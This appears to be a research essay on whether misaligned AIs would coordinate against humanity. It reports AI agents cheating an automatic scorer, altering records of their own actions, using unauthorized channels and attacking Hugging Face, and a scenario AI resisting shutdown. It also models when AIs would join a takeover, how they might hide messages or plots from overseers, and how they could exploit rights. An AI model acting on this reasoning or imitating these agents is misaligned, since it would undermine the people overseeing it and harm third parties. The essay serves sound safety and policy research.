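One commenter on Ruthenis's post objected that colonial history went differently. The colonial powers raced one another to claim territory, cooperated very little, and often fought, while various tribes sided with one power or another. Ruthenis asked how often the colonized ended up better off, especially when they tried to play both sides. The commenter didn't claim that they generally did, but said that some peoples, such as the Cherokees, did much better than others, such as the Susquehannock and the Pequot, and that the choice of colonial ally was probably important.

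The commenter's objection weakens the alliance claim more than Ruthenis's reply supports it. Ruthenis is probably right that weak peoples usually lost. Even the Cherokees lost their lands to Andrew Jackson's government. But the alliance claim is that the strong parties side with each other, and the colonial powers often didn't, although they could talk to each other far more easily than to the people they colonized. France and Spain, for example, fought over Naples. Frequent talks don't remove the other obstacles to a bargain, such as hidden strengths and sudden shifts in power. If AIs fought over the Earth the way European powers fought over North America, humans could lose nearly everything without any alliance against them.

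Another commenter doubted that AIs would have the chance to negotiate, for much the same reason as Drexler. Much of today's large-scale software already handles one short request at a time and then forgets it. An AI run this way wouldn't know who had sent a request or whether anyone was watching, and would have no spare computing time for plotting. The commenter didn't claim that this setup was foolproof, and the argument doesn't apply to AIs that run for long periods and can exchange messages.

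### Why not side with humans?

Lukas Finnveden has suggested that misaligned AIs might collude even if they came from completely separate projects. In July 2025, in the comments on Kokotajlo's post about Vitalik Buterin's critique of *AI 2027*, the researcher Tom Davidson asked him why they would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans. If just one faction of AIs sided with humans, it could expose all the others.

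Davidson thought that AIs would communicate with each other no better than with humans, which contradicts Ruthenis's main premise. He pointed out that humans can make their offers openly. AIs under supervision would have to hide theirs, so his view is plausible as long as the supervision works. Ruthenis's view is more plausible once AIs can talk freely or send messages that people can't find.

Davidson's best argument was that an AI planning a takeover gives its partners less reason to believe its promises. Humans can make promises through legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. The AI can't use those institutions, and it is openly telling its partners that it means to break the law and lie to people. Davidson compared this to revolutions, in which the winners often turn on each other because they have undermined the rule of law, and to countries that have one coup after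 another.

Finnveden replied that the AIs wouldn't need to rely on promises if they could arrange for each to have bargaining power after the takeover. For instance, the paperclip AI could control the power stations that supply the staple AI's mills, and the staple AI could control the mines that supply the paperclip AI's mills. He said he would consider a coordinated takeover meaningfully less likely if such arrangements turned out to be very difficult.

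Davidson suggested that humans and AIs could use the same kind of arrangement. Finnveden thought this would be hard without a government's support, because a few individuals can't give AIs legal rights that people are unlikely to take back, or weapons that would let them punish humans for breaking a promise. Such weapons would also make it easier for AIs to cheat humans.

### How much humans would have to offer

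Finnveden had already told Davidson that humans were less than 50 percent likely to credibly offer AIs a large share of all future resources, even if doing so could prevent a takeover. He added that giving up so much would itself be a serious loss.

An AI that values resources linearly and has an even chance of taking over wouldn't cooperate for less than half the universe, according to Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*. It would want even more if it didn't trust the offer. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI*, Finnveden imagines that humans sincerely offer half of all future resources. They have perhaps a 50 percent chance of keeping their word, and the AI might halve the offer's value again because it can't be sure its evidence is real. The offer is then worth an eighth of everything to the AI, and Finnveden thinks it might prevent a takeover attempt with a 10 percent chance of success.

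Human offers work better when more AIs would share the gains from a takeover. Suppose several equally strong AIs have an even chance of taking over together, would split everything equally, and value a human promise at a quarter of its face value. If there are two AIs, each expects 25 percent of everything from the takeover, and humans would have to promise one of them the entire universe to match that. If there are twenty, each expects only 2.5 percent, so a promise of 10 percent is enough. The other nineteen could offer that AI a larger share, but only by reducing their own. Finnveden writes in his notes that humans and AIs start out in a similar position, since neither can easily make credible promises, so a decent amount of effort might make humans the more attractive partner.

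AIs with diminishing returns to resources would also accept less. An AI that values resources by their square root would accept a guaranteed quarter of the universe instead of a 50% chance of all of it. Davidson pointed out that humans wouldn't need to offer such AIs much, and that only a few people, rather than all of humanity, would have to agree to provide it. Finnveden agreed, saying his doubts were about resource-hungry AIs. In his notes, he suggests that very easily satisfied AIs might not even need a formal promise. If one person in a thousand, out of gratitude, gave a thousandth of their resources to an AI that had helped prevent a takeover, it would get about a millionth of everything.

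### Which AI is telling the truth

Suppose the staple AI warns humans that the paperclip AI has put a backdoor in a steel mill's software, and the paperclip AI answers that the staple AI put it there. If nobody can read the code well enough to find out who wrote it, humans can't tell which accusation is true. Finnveden thought that humans would probably be unable to settle such disputes at some level of AI capability, and that they would also be unable to tell which technical proposals would leave them in charge.

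Davidson asked Finnveden whether he expected methods like debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge, to stop working. Finnveden said he did, mainly because an AI may know things that people have no way to check. A dishonest AI may also be able to build an argument so complicated that the judge can't find the mistake.

But some evidence is easy to understand. Davidson's examples were an AI that had tried to copy itself out of the company's computers, and experiments showing that an AI had withheld a correct answer it knew. He conceded that AIs expecting another AI to expose them might consider only plans too complicated to explain to humans. That would still restrict them, since they would have to reject any simple plan, however likely it was to work.

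Ruthenis has a different worry about paying AIs to expose each other. If people hired an AI to look for secret messages between other AIs, the first message it found could be a convincing argument for turning against humans.

### Promises that courts can enforce

An AI can't use the courts Davidson has in mind, because it isn't a legal person and so can't sign a contract or sue anyone who breaks one. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), the law professor Peter Salib argues for giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property, and sue people who interfere with either. He is considering AIs whose goals partly overlap with ours, and thinks how they treat us depends on how we treat them.

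Cleo Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) describes a way to make deals with AIs without giving them new legal rights, which Nardo expects to come too late. The company that runs an AI signs contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. Each person agrees to publicly recommend that AIs work for the company, and the company agrees to pay that person if the AI turns out to have been safe and useful. Each person also promises the AI to spend the money as it asks. No court would enforce that promise, so the AI has to trust these people to keep it. The AI also has to expect courts to enforce their contracts with the company as usual, but it doesn't have to trust the company or expect courts to protect its own rights.

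Suppose the staple AI thinks it is 80 percent likely that the contracts are real, 90 percent likely that the courts would still enforce them when payment was due, and 90 percent likely that its chosen person would keep the promise. A promise of ten mills is then worth about six and a half mills to it. If the paperclip AI proposes a takeover with an even chance of success, and the staple AI is 70 percent sure of getting its share afterward, the paperclip AI would have to offer more than eighteen mills to match that promise. So Davidson is right that the law can give humans an advantage, but its size depends on whether the AI believes the contracts exist.

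Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that human promises are hard for an AI to believe because humans control almost everything it sees and remembers. A company could show the staple AI a forged contract, for example. Nardo had no clever solution but expected the problem to be smaller for AIs that work freely on the internet, since faking a video call with a trusted person is harder than faking an email. However, AIs working freely are also harder to monitor. Nardo now thinks an AI would trust a deal mostly because particular people are known to keep their promises, and less because of the legal mechanism.

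A long delay would also make the promise less valuable to the AI. One commenter on Nardo's proposal wanted to postpone payment until humanity could reliably detect dangerous AIs and stop them. If that took ten years, and the AI counted each year as nine-tenths as important as the one before, the payment would be worth about 35 percent as much to it as an immediate payment. A commenter on Finnveden's notes worried that a company might not be powerful enough by then to keep its promise, and that a broken promise would make other human promises less credible.

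*Agenda*, a paper on infrastructure for trading with partially misaligned AIs, offers another proposal, in which each side has an AI delegate that it trusts. The delegates would negotiate in a secure environment and publish the result, and then their memories would be erased. This would let humans bargain at the speed of AIs without revealing their security measures. But it requires an AI that humans can trust, and people who had one might not have considered playing misaligned AIs off against each other.

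### As AIs become more capable

Most of the advantages Davidson describes belong to humans while they can still supervise AIs, and most of those Ruthenis and Finnveden describe would come later.

| Advantage | While humans can supervise AIs | As AIs become more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, detailed talks | Humans can make offers openly and limit what AIs send each other | Passes to AIs as they find ways to communicate that humans can't detect |
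| Legal institutions | Humans have them | Remains with humans only while courts can still control property and punish cheating |
| Believable promises | Neither side finds this easy | Could go either way |
| Something to offer | Humans own nearly everything | Shrinks as AIs become able to take it |
| Judging accusations | Humans can check simple evidence | Weakens as plots become more complicated |
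| Skill at making deals | Neither side has much experience | Passes to AIs, as Davidson conceded |

It is hard to say whether humans or AIs would make the more believable promises, because a more capable AI is better at judging both. Finnveden notes that an AI that developers can fool completely probably isn't much of a threat, while an AI that can tell true from false might also recognize a real offer. But a commenter on his notes warned that teaching an AI enough about the world to trust an offer could also make it more dangerous. AIs might also learn to check one another's promises, and if they became much better at that than at judging humans, they would find each other's promises more believable.

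This suggests that deals with humans are most likely to work during a limited period when AIs know enough to believe an offer but aren't strong enough to ignore it. *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs with at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. It guesses that their prospects would improve drastically once they could do all AI research themselves, partly because people would lose oversight of them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* agrees that humans' difficulty making credible promises is a major obstacle, but considers it easier to overcome than earlier work did.

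## Acting together: thresholds, informers and first movers

Even if AIs would all gain from ending human control and had turned down every human offer, each might prefer to wait until it was sure the others would act. The evidence on whether they would act together is more varied than the evidence on the earlier steps. It includes game theory, seventy years of coups, experiments with groups of language models, and a July 2026 incident in which about 700 AI agents attacked a company together.

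### Two equilibria

Suppose a hundred equally strong AIs can take over only if at least seventy of them join in. An AI that joins gets *V* = 100 if the attempt succeeds and nothing if it fails, because humans then switch it off. An AI that stays out keeps working under human control, which is worth *s* = 20 to it. Joining is worth *V* times the chance of success, so an AI should join only if it thinks that chance is above *s*/*V*, or 20 percent.

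If each of the hundred AIs expects the others to join, joining is worth 100 to it and staying out is worth 20, so they all join. If each expects the others to stay out, joining is worth nothing and staying out is still worth 20, so none of them join. Both outcomes are equilibria, so although all hundred would be better off after a takeover, their shared interest doesn't determine which outcome occurs.

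### How slight uncertainty picks one

Economists use a method called global games to predict which equilibrium the players will reach. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced it in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin developed it in 2003. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) describes the overthrow of a government as its standard application. The method assumes that the players don't know exactly how strong the government is. In the AI example, each AI would have its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the share of AIs that must join.

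1. An AI that thinks the attempt would fail even if everyone joined will stay out whatever the others do. An AI that thinks it could succeed alone will join whatever the others do.
2. An AI that thinks nearly everyone must join knows that about half of the others have higher estimates than its own. Many of them will stay out, so it stays out too. AIs with slightly lower estimates can foresee this and also stay out, and so on downward.
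3. The opposite reasoning spreads upward from the AIs that would join alone. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and each AI joins if its estimate is below the cutoff.

An AI whose estimate falls exactly on the cutoff can't tell whether its estimate is among the highest or the lowest. As far as it knows, the share of AIs with lower estimates, which are the ones that will join, could equally well be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If the takeover needs a share *t*, the chance that enough AIs join is therefore 1 − *t*, and joining is worth (1 − *t*)*V*. This equals the value of staying out when

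*t* = 1 − *s*/*V*

With a prize of 100 for joining a successful takeover and 20 for staying out, the cutoff is 80 percent. If the cutoff were 90 percent, an AI whose estimate was exactly at the cutoff would expect only 10 from joining and would stay out. If it were 70 percent, an AI at the cutoff would expect 30 and would join. So if the estimates are nearly exact, all hundred AIs join a takeover that needs seventy of them, but a takeover that needs eighty-five doesn't happen, although all the AIs would gain from it.

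Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments with people that gave the prediction only limited support, and others in which people seemed to think just a few steps ahead. AIs might think further ahead, but each would also have to believe that the others did. The prediction also fails if the AIs all rely on the same information. If they all read one accurate report that seventy must join, each knows what the others know, and both equilibria are possible again. Baker and colleagues' version gives a single prediction only if the error in each private estimate is less than about two and a half times the spread in what everyone knows beforehand. AIs that could talk freely might therefore settle together on either a takeover or leaving things as they are.

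### What moves the cutoff

Humans could reward informers. If an AI gets 40 for reporting the plot instead of 20 for staying out, the cutoff falls from 80 percent to 60, and the AIs no longer attempt the takeover that needs seventy of them. Anything else that makes life under human control better for AIs also lowers the cutoff. The table shows the cutoff under several other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Largest share of AIs a takeover can need |
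|---|---|
| No change | 80% |
| Informers get 40 | 60% |
| Informers are promised 40 but think humans are only half likely to pay it | 70% |
| Success is worth 50 to each member instead of 100 | 60% |
| AIs that stayed out get 60 if the others succeed | 67% |
| AIs that stayed out get nothing if the others succeed | 83% |

The last two rows depend on what the winners do afterward. If the AIs disable a single off switch that controls all of them, those that stayed out are freed too, so each AI would rather let the others take the risk. Talking doesn't help much here, because an AI that plans to stay out still gains by urging the others to join. A coalition that punishes bystanders avoids this problem because staying out is no longer safe.

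Informers also tell humans about the plot, which the table leaves out. Suppose twenty AIs are all needed for a takeover, one report is enough to stop it, and each AI has a 5 percent chance of talking. The chance that nobody talks is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the plot is worth about 36 to each member. That is more than the 20 for staying out but less than the 40 for informing, so all twenty would be tempted to inform and the plot would collapse.

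This assumes that each AI decides independently. Twenty copies of one model might all reason alike, in which case they would be little more likely to leak the plot than a single copy. AIs with different goals and training probably have more varied reasons to leak it, so the alliance claim describes a plot that should be harder to keep secret than one among copies.

### Coups

Coups are probably the best-studied case of people who must decide whether to join a takeover without knowing what the others will do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for his book *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that most officers want above all to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting one another. A coup therefore succeeds if officers expect one another to go along with it. This explains why plotters often seize the radio station, where they can announce that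 they have already won. It also helps explain why coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, since generals can influence what the rest of the army expects.

Baker and colleagues built a statistical model of a similar idea using the global games method. Their data cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021, with one observation per country per year. Of the 10,764 observations, 839 included a coup attempt, and 376 of the attempts succeeded. The dataset doesn't record how many people took part, so they treated coups with broad popular support as strong attempts and those recorded as conspiracies as weak ones. Of the 82 strong attempts, 71 succeeded, and none of the 198 weak ones did. The remaining attempts succeeded 55 percent of the time.

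These figures fit the theory, but it is suspicious that every weak attempt failed. A coup may be recorded as a conspiracy because the government stopped it before anyone else could join.

The model also treats plotters' potential gain from a coup separately from the difficulty of overthrowing the government. In a simulation that made every country one standard deviation more democratic, the number of attempts fell by about 7 percent because plotters had less to gain. Giving plotters better information had almost no effect on the number of attempts or successes. It mostly reduced the few cases in which many people joined a coup that then failed. But Baker and colleagues assume that the expected gain alone determines whether anyone attempts a coup, so their data can't rule out that stronger governments discourage attempts.

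They also found that governments with more protection against coups were, if anything, easier to overthrow. They suggest this is because the governments in the most danger adopt the most protection. People who compare AI companies in the future might run into the same problem if the companies with the most dangerous AIs also have the most safeguards.

Hundreds of groups have attempted coups, even though officers who overthrow a government together often have rival ambitions and later turn on one another, as in the juntas that Acemoglu and his co-authors studied. This gives some support to the claim that misaligned AIs would ally against humanity. But fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and many plotters must have been wrong about who would follow them.

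### Moving early or waiting

An AI also has to decide when to act. If it waits, it can gather knowledge and resources, but humans may retrain it or build other AIs that want the same resources. A simple model of this tradeoff, from online discussions of AI risk, assumes that the AI must first defeat humans and then win a war against all the other AIs, which are as strong as it is. Its chance of ending up with everything is therefore its chance of defeating humans divided by the number of AIs.

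In the table, the AI starts with a 1 percent chance of defeating humans and no rivals. The fast learner's chance doubles each year, while the number of AIs grows by half. The slow learner's chance grows by half each year, while the number of AIs doubles.

| Year | Fast learner's chance of winning everything | Slow learner's chance of winning everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
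| 4 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

The fast learner should wait until year 7, when it is sure of defeating humans, and then attack before more rivals appear. The slow learner should attack immediately, although it will almost certainly fail. If many AIs were in the slow learner's position, people would see a series of failed attacks long before one that could succeed, and would have time to respond.

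The risk of being retrained or replaced makes waiting less attractive. If there is a chance *q* each year that humans replace the fast learner or change its goals, waiting a year multiplies its prospects by 2(1 − *q*)/1.5, so it should wait only if *q* is below 25 percent. AI companies now replace their models more often than that, though an AI would lose nothing if its successor had the same goals. An AI about to be shut down has nothing to gain by waiting. In one AI Futures Project scenario, the misaligned Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight" when OpenBrain moved to shut it down.

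The battle royale model is seriously limited here because each AI attacks alone. When AIs can attack together, waiting also changes how many of them must join. Suppose a takeover needs 90 percent of the AIs today but will need only 70 percent in two years, because the AIs keep getting stronger. If the AIs are willing to attack only once the required share falls to 80 percent, none of them will attack until then, and they will all attack at about the same time. A long period without attacks would therefore be weak evidence that AIs with an interest in a takeover would never attempt one. An AI facing retraining this week can't wait that long, but the others have no reason to attack sooner for its sake.

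The AIs could also move one after another. Suppose a takeover needs four out of five AIs, and each can see what the others have done. Once three have moved, the fourth gets 100 for certain if it joins. The earlier AIs can foresee this, so in theory the first can safely start. In practice it might doubt that the others will follow. If it thinks each of the next three is 60 percent likely to follow, the chance that all three do is about 22 percent. Its expected payoff from starting is then about 22, slightly more than the 20 it gets for staying out. If informers get 40, it has to think each is at least 74 percent likely to follow before starting is the better choice. Humans also have time to react between moves, so a slow sequence is much riskier for the AIs than a fast one.

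### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they did instead. For the investigation, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

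They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its models communicated through unauthorized channels and compromised Hugging Face's systems and some of OpenAI's own.

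The agents were trying to cheat on their tests. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they wanted to make an automatic scorer pass them anyway. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked by searching Hugging Face's systems. METR found that agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignments, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage discussed on the report's LessWrong page.

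Participation grew in a way that resembles the threshold game. About 20 percent of the agents on the message board were involved until one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, and the share then rose to more than 90 percent within hours. Like a radio broadcast in a coup, the announcement may have given all the agents the same evidence that the attempt was working.

The agents also had very little to lose. Those with impossible tasks expected to fail if they stayed out, and many of the others believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they shouldn't have. In the threshold game, an AI that gets nothing for staying out will join an attempt that needs almost everyone. Agents recruiting volunteers for risky experiments used this argument, telling one candidate that its score was already worthless. So the high participation shows how such agents behave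 when they gain nothing by cooperating with humans, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that expect to do well by following the rules.

The incident is also weak evidence that AIs with different goals would ally. METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of a single internal model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Almost all of them had been given the same kind of test by the same developer and wanted the same thing, a general way to fool the scorer. One agent can use such a trick without leaving less for the others, so they never had to divide anything the way the paperclip AI and the staple AI would have to divide the steel. One researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which could explain part of their behavior.

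Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, wrote in a summary of the investigation that agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. Many tried to alter the records of their own actions to fool the scorer. The agents attacked a company without setting out to end human control over themselves.

METR's investigators had so much material that they relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyze it, and they warn that this may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. They examined only the period up to July 13, although OpenAI has said its own systems remained compromised after that date.

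More worryingly, the investigators also found that agents often risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group instead of leaving the work to others, according to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Free riding is one of the main obstacles to joint action in the threshold game, so agents that tend to help their peers would be much easier to organize. It is unclear whether these agents would also help AIs from another developer.

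Cotra thinks the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She expects that within another six months AIs will be able to set up a hidden operation inside the company that runs them, which could later bring in newer and more capable models and take over the company's work. One commenter read her as predicting only the hidden operation within six months, not a takeover, which is a much weaker forecast. Either way, her scenario has one company's agents acting as a bloc, so it doesn't require an alliance between AIs with different goals.

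### Tipping a group

A small, determined minority can sometimes change what a whole group does. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, tested this on groups of AI agents. In each round, two randomly chosen agents picked a word at the same time and tried to match. Each agent remembered its recent rounds, and over time the group settled on one word. The researchers then added committed agents that always used a different word, and worked out how many it took to make everyone else switch.

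Experiments with people have found that a committed minority of about 25 percent is enough to change a group's convention, and theoretical estimates range from 10 to 40 percent. Among AI agents, the share needed depended heavily on the pair of words being tested. In groups running a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3 percent could replace one word with another, but reversing that change took more than 63 percent. Some changes happened without any committed agents, and others were impossible with any number of them. The same pair of words could also give very different results with another model.

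Flint and colleagues also found that a group sometimes changes more easily in two steps than in one. A minority too small to move everyone directly from one word to another could first move them to a third word, then to the one it wanted. Fewer than 10 percent of the two-step routes required less total commitment than the direct change, but a test of whether a group can resist one particular change may miss an easier route to the same result.

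The Hugging Face agents also began by asking each other for help with their tasks, then shared ways to cheat, then ran joint projects to fool the scorer, and finally attacked Hugging Face. An agent that would have refused to attack on the first day might have agreed after three days of smaller violations. METR didn't test this, and many of the agents that joined the attack had arrived only shortly before it.

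The percentages from the word experiments can't be assumed to hold for a takeover. An agent that used the wrong word lost only a match, and no word served one agent's goals better than another's. Each group consisted of copies of a single small model. Flint and colleagues show that a group's resistance depends on what it is asked to switch to, and that researchers have to measure it for each case.

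The threshold game gives a rough idea of how committed AIs would affect a takeover attempt when more is at stake. Suppose a quarter of the AIs will join a takeover whatever the others do, and the rest decide as before. The cutoff rises only from 80 percent to 85, because the undecided AIs were already willing to join most attempts. If a quarter of the AIs will never join, the cutoff falls from 80 percent to 60, the same drop as when humans pay informers 40. In this example, an AI that reliably refuses does four times as much to prevent a takeover as an AI that reliably joins does to bring one about. The difference shrinks as staying out becomes more valuable, until the two effects are equal when staying out is worth half the prize.

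## How human treatment of AIs changes the case for joining

An AI deciding whether to join a takeover has to compare it with life under human control, and humans largely determine how good that life is for the AI. In the threshold game, better rewards for informers made a takeover harder to organize, and better treatment of every loyal AI should have a similar effect. The paperclip AI, for example, would have more paperclips to lose by joining, whether or not it felt grateful. Treatment might also matter because the law treats all AIs as property, so AIs with different goals might come to see themselves as one group with a shared grievance and help each other. The evidence about incentives is mostly game theory and legal argument, while the evidence about shared grievances comes from a few experiments and from what AI agents post online.

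### Why conflict is the default

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) starts from the fact that an AI belongs to its developer, which may delete it, retrain it or take whatever it earns. A company would much rather have an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 80 percent than by 40 percent, so it has a reason to replace even a moderately misaligned AI. The company gets the benefit of replacing it, but if the AI fights back, most of the harm may fall on other people. The AI can also expect police and governments to side with the company, which gives it a reason to disable them as well as the company.

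In one model, humans and AIs are the two players in a game. Each can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. For humans, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AIs.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

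If humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs therefore do better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. Both sides end up with 1,000 when both could have had 3,000, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect to be deleted.

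The result depends on the payoffs, since neither side would want to break a peace if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 2,500. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The model also assumes the alliance by treating all AIs as one player. They defend this by suggesting that the first human-level AI, with many copies that share its goals, may be the only one that matters. The model fits the paperclip AI and the staple AI less well, though each would face a similar comparison when deciding whether to join the other.

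### Why promises of kind treatment are fragile

One obvious remedy is to protect AIs from needless deletion and retraining while letting their owners decide what work they do. In Salib and Goldstein's game with these protections, humans still exploit AIs but treat them less badly, so obedient AIs get a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs obey because they would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans keep exploiting them because they would get only 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone.

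This peace can fail if the payoffs change. If attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no protection of this kind can end it. The AIs must get more than 1,000 to obey, and humans must get more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving AIs alone, but there is only 3,999 to divide.

The AIs also have little reason to believe the promise. Treating the AIs better always leaves humans with less, so humans would be tempted to break the promise, especially if they feared that AIs were about to become stronger. In this model, humans would also be less safe if they became kinder and left the AIs alone, because the AIs could then get 5,000 by attacking.

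### Rights to trade

Salib and Goldstein recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, all of which corporations already have. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Both sides gain from each deal, so humans don't have to give anything up to keep the AIs peaceful.

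In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. The argument holds only if neither side knows which deal will be the last, since a side that knew would attack just before it.

The calculation leaves out discounting. According to the paper, including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but discounting can also defeat the argument. If an AI counts each deal as δ times as important as the one before, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. The AI must then count each year as at least 80 percent as important as the last if it makes one deal a day, or about 97 percent if it makes one a week. Trade therefore restrains an AI best when the AI is far-sighted and trades often.

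War also remains possible in their final version of the game, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, an AI should choose trade only if it thinks humans are more than 50 percent likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17 percent chance is enough.

An AI could also trade peacefully for years, keep its earnings, and attack later. By then, only the prospect of future trade would deter it. If it expected humans to have nothing more to offer after another 1,000 deals, an attack would be worth 5,000 to it and the remaining trade only 3,000. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights stop protecting humans once AIs want nothing from them. They think comparative advantage could delay this for a long time, as long as AIs are short of computer chips and not of the energy that people also need.

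There is evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in neither case was one group about to become far more capable than the other.

These rights could weaken an alliance by giving each AI something to lose. A right to sue would also make promises to reward informers easier to believe, because an informer could take the humans to court if they didn't pay. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own the computers they need and their own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). It adds that a legal order would protect AIs from each other. The staple AI might prefer human courts to sharing a lawless world with the paperclip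 AI, at least while those courts could still restrain the paperclip AI.

### Barnett's case for freedom

Matthew Barnett expects unaligned AIs to appear well before any of them can take over the world, and to campaign for legal rights. He argues that as long as their owners can delete or retrain them at will, they have a reason to hide their goals and try to escape. Humans would respond with tighter controls, and the AIs with better deception. A paperclip AI of roughly human ability that could own property would do better to buy or make paperclips openly than to steal them, which could get it shut down. Barnett would keep some controls on AIs that had rights. He thinks little would be lost by granting rights to AIs that turned out to be aligned, because they could give their income away.

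In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) also worry that strict control could provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. They would reduce control gradually as an AI matured and negotiate with it, much as parents do with a growing child. The analogy assumes that the AI, like most children, will come to care about the people who raised it.

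One critic compared Barnett's proposal to stopping burglary by handing burglars the money. An AI that can own property can make more paperclips than one that can't, but it might make still more if it also secretly released a pandemic. The critic imagined an AI that could double its wealth by killing the people it dealt with, but had a 40 percent chance of getting caught and losing everything. On average, the killings would leave it with 1.2 times its present wealth. The threat of punishment would deter this AI only if its chance of getting caught were more than 50 percent.

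Barnett replied that people want different things too, and mostly live together in peace because laws and customs make crime unprofitable. The critic thought most people obey because they badly want to fit in, which an AI might not. Barnett's reply is reasonable for crimes that are easy to trace, but weaker for an untraceable pandemic, which even a few AIs could cause.

Concessions might also invite further demands. If people paid an AI not to release a pandemic, the critic pointed out, it or another AI could demand far more five minutes later. Granting AIs rights before any threat avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't reward threats. But AIs might still use their new rights to press for more.

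Rights can also make an AI more powerful. In the threshold game, where a successful takeover is worth 100 to the paperclip AI and staying loyal is worth 20, the AI joins a takeover if the chance of success is above 20 percent. Rights that make loyalty worth 40 raise that threshold to 40 percent. But if the AI spends its earnings on chips and robots that raise the chance of success from 15 percent to 45 percent, it is loyal without rights and rebels with them. Rights are therefore safest when they give AIs things that are useful for their goals but not for fighting, and few things an AI wants are like that.

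Rights give an AI little reason to stay loyal if it is almost certain to win. If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, an AI with a 95 percent chance of success would stay loyal only if rights made loyalty worth more than 95. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of defeating humans but also risk losing.

### Rights with an off switch

If AIs had a right to go on existing, humans might lose the legal power to shut down a dangerous one. Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark and others have raised this worry, according to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026). Alexander and Simon respond by distinguishing an off switch, which suspends an AI and stores its weights and current state so that people can restart it, from a kill switch, which destroys the AI.

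Courts already let governments quarantine people, commit them to hospitals against their will, and hold them before trial, even though these people have full rights. Alexander and Simon conclude that US law could require an off switch even in AIs that it recognized as natural persons, the legal category that includes humans, as long as somebody regularly reviewed whether each suspension was still necessary. Requiring an off switch in an AI with only the legal status of a corporation wouldn't raise the same legal problem, because states can already dissolve corporations. Alexander and Simon don't think today's language models qualify as natural persons, and they don't recommend building any AI that would.

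A reversible switch changes the incentives most for far-sighted AIs. Suppose humans suspend the paperclip AI for ten years and it then carries on as before. If it values each year 0.99 times as much as the year before, it loses about 10 percent of the value of its future. If it values each year 0.9 times as much, it loses about 65 percent. Deletion would make it lose all of that value in both cases. In the confrontation model, far-sighted AIs had the most to gain from removing the off switch, so humans would most like to reassure them.

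The paperclip AI has to believe, though, that people will restart it before the staple AI takes its mills. A permanent suspension would be as bad for it as deletion. Humans might also suspend AIs more often if mistakes were easy to undo. For the most far-sighted AI in this example, a 10 percent risk of a ten-year suspension is about as bad as a 1 percent risk of deletion.

### What developers have promised

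AI developers can make some promises to their models without new laws. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models before retiring them.

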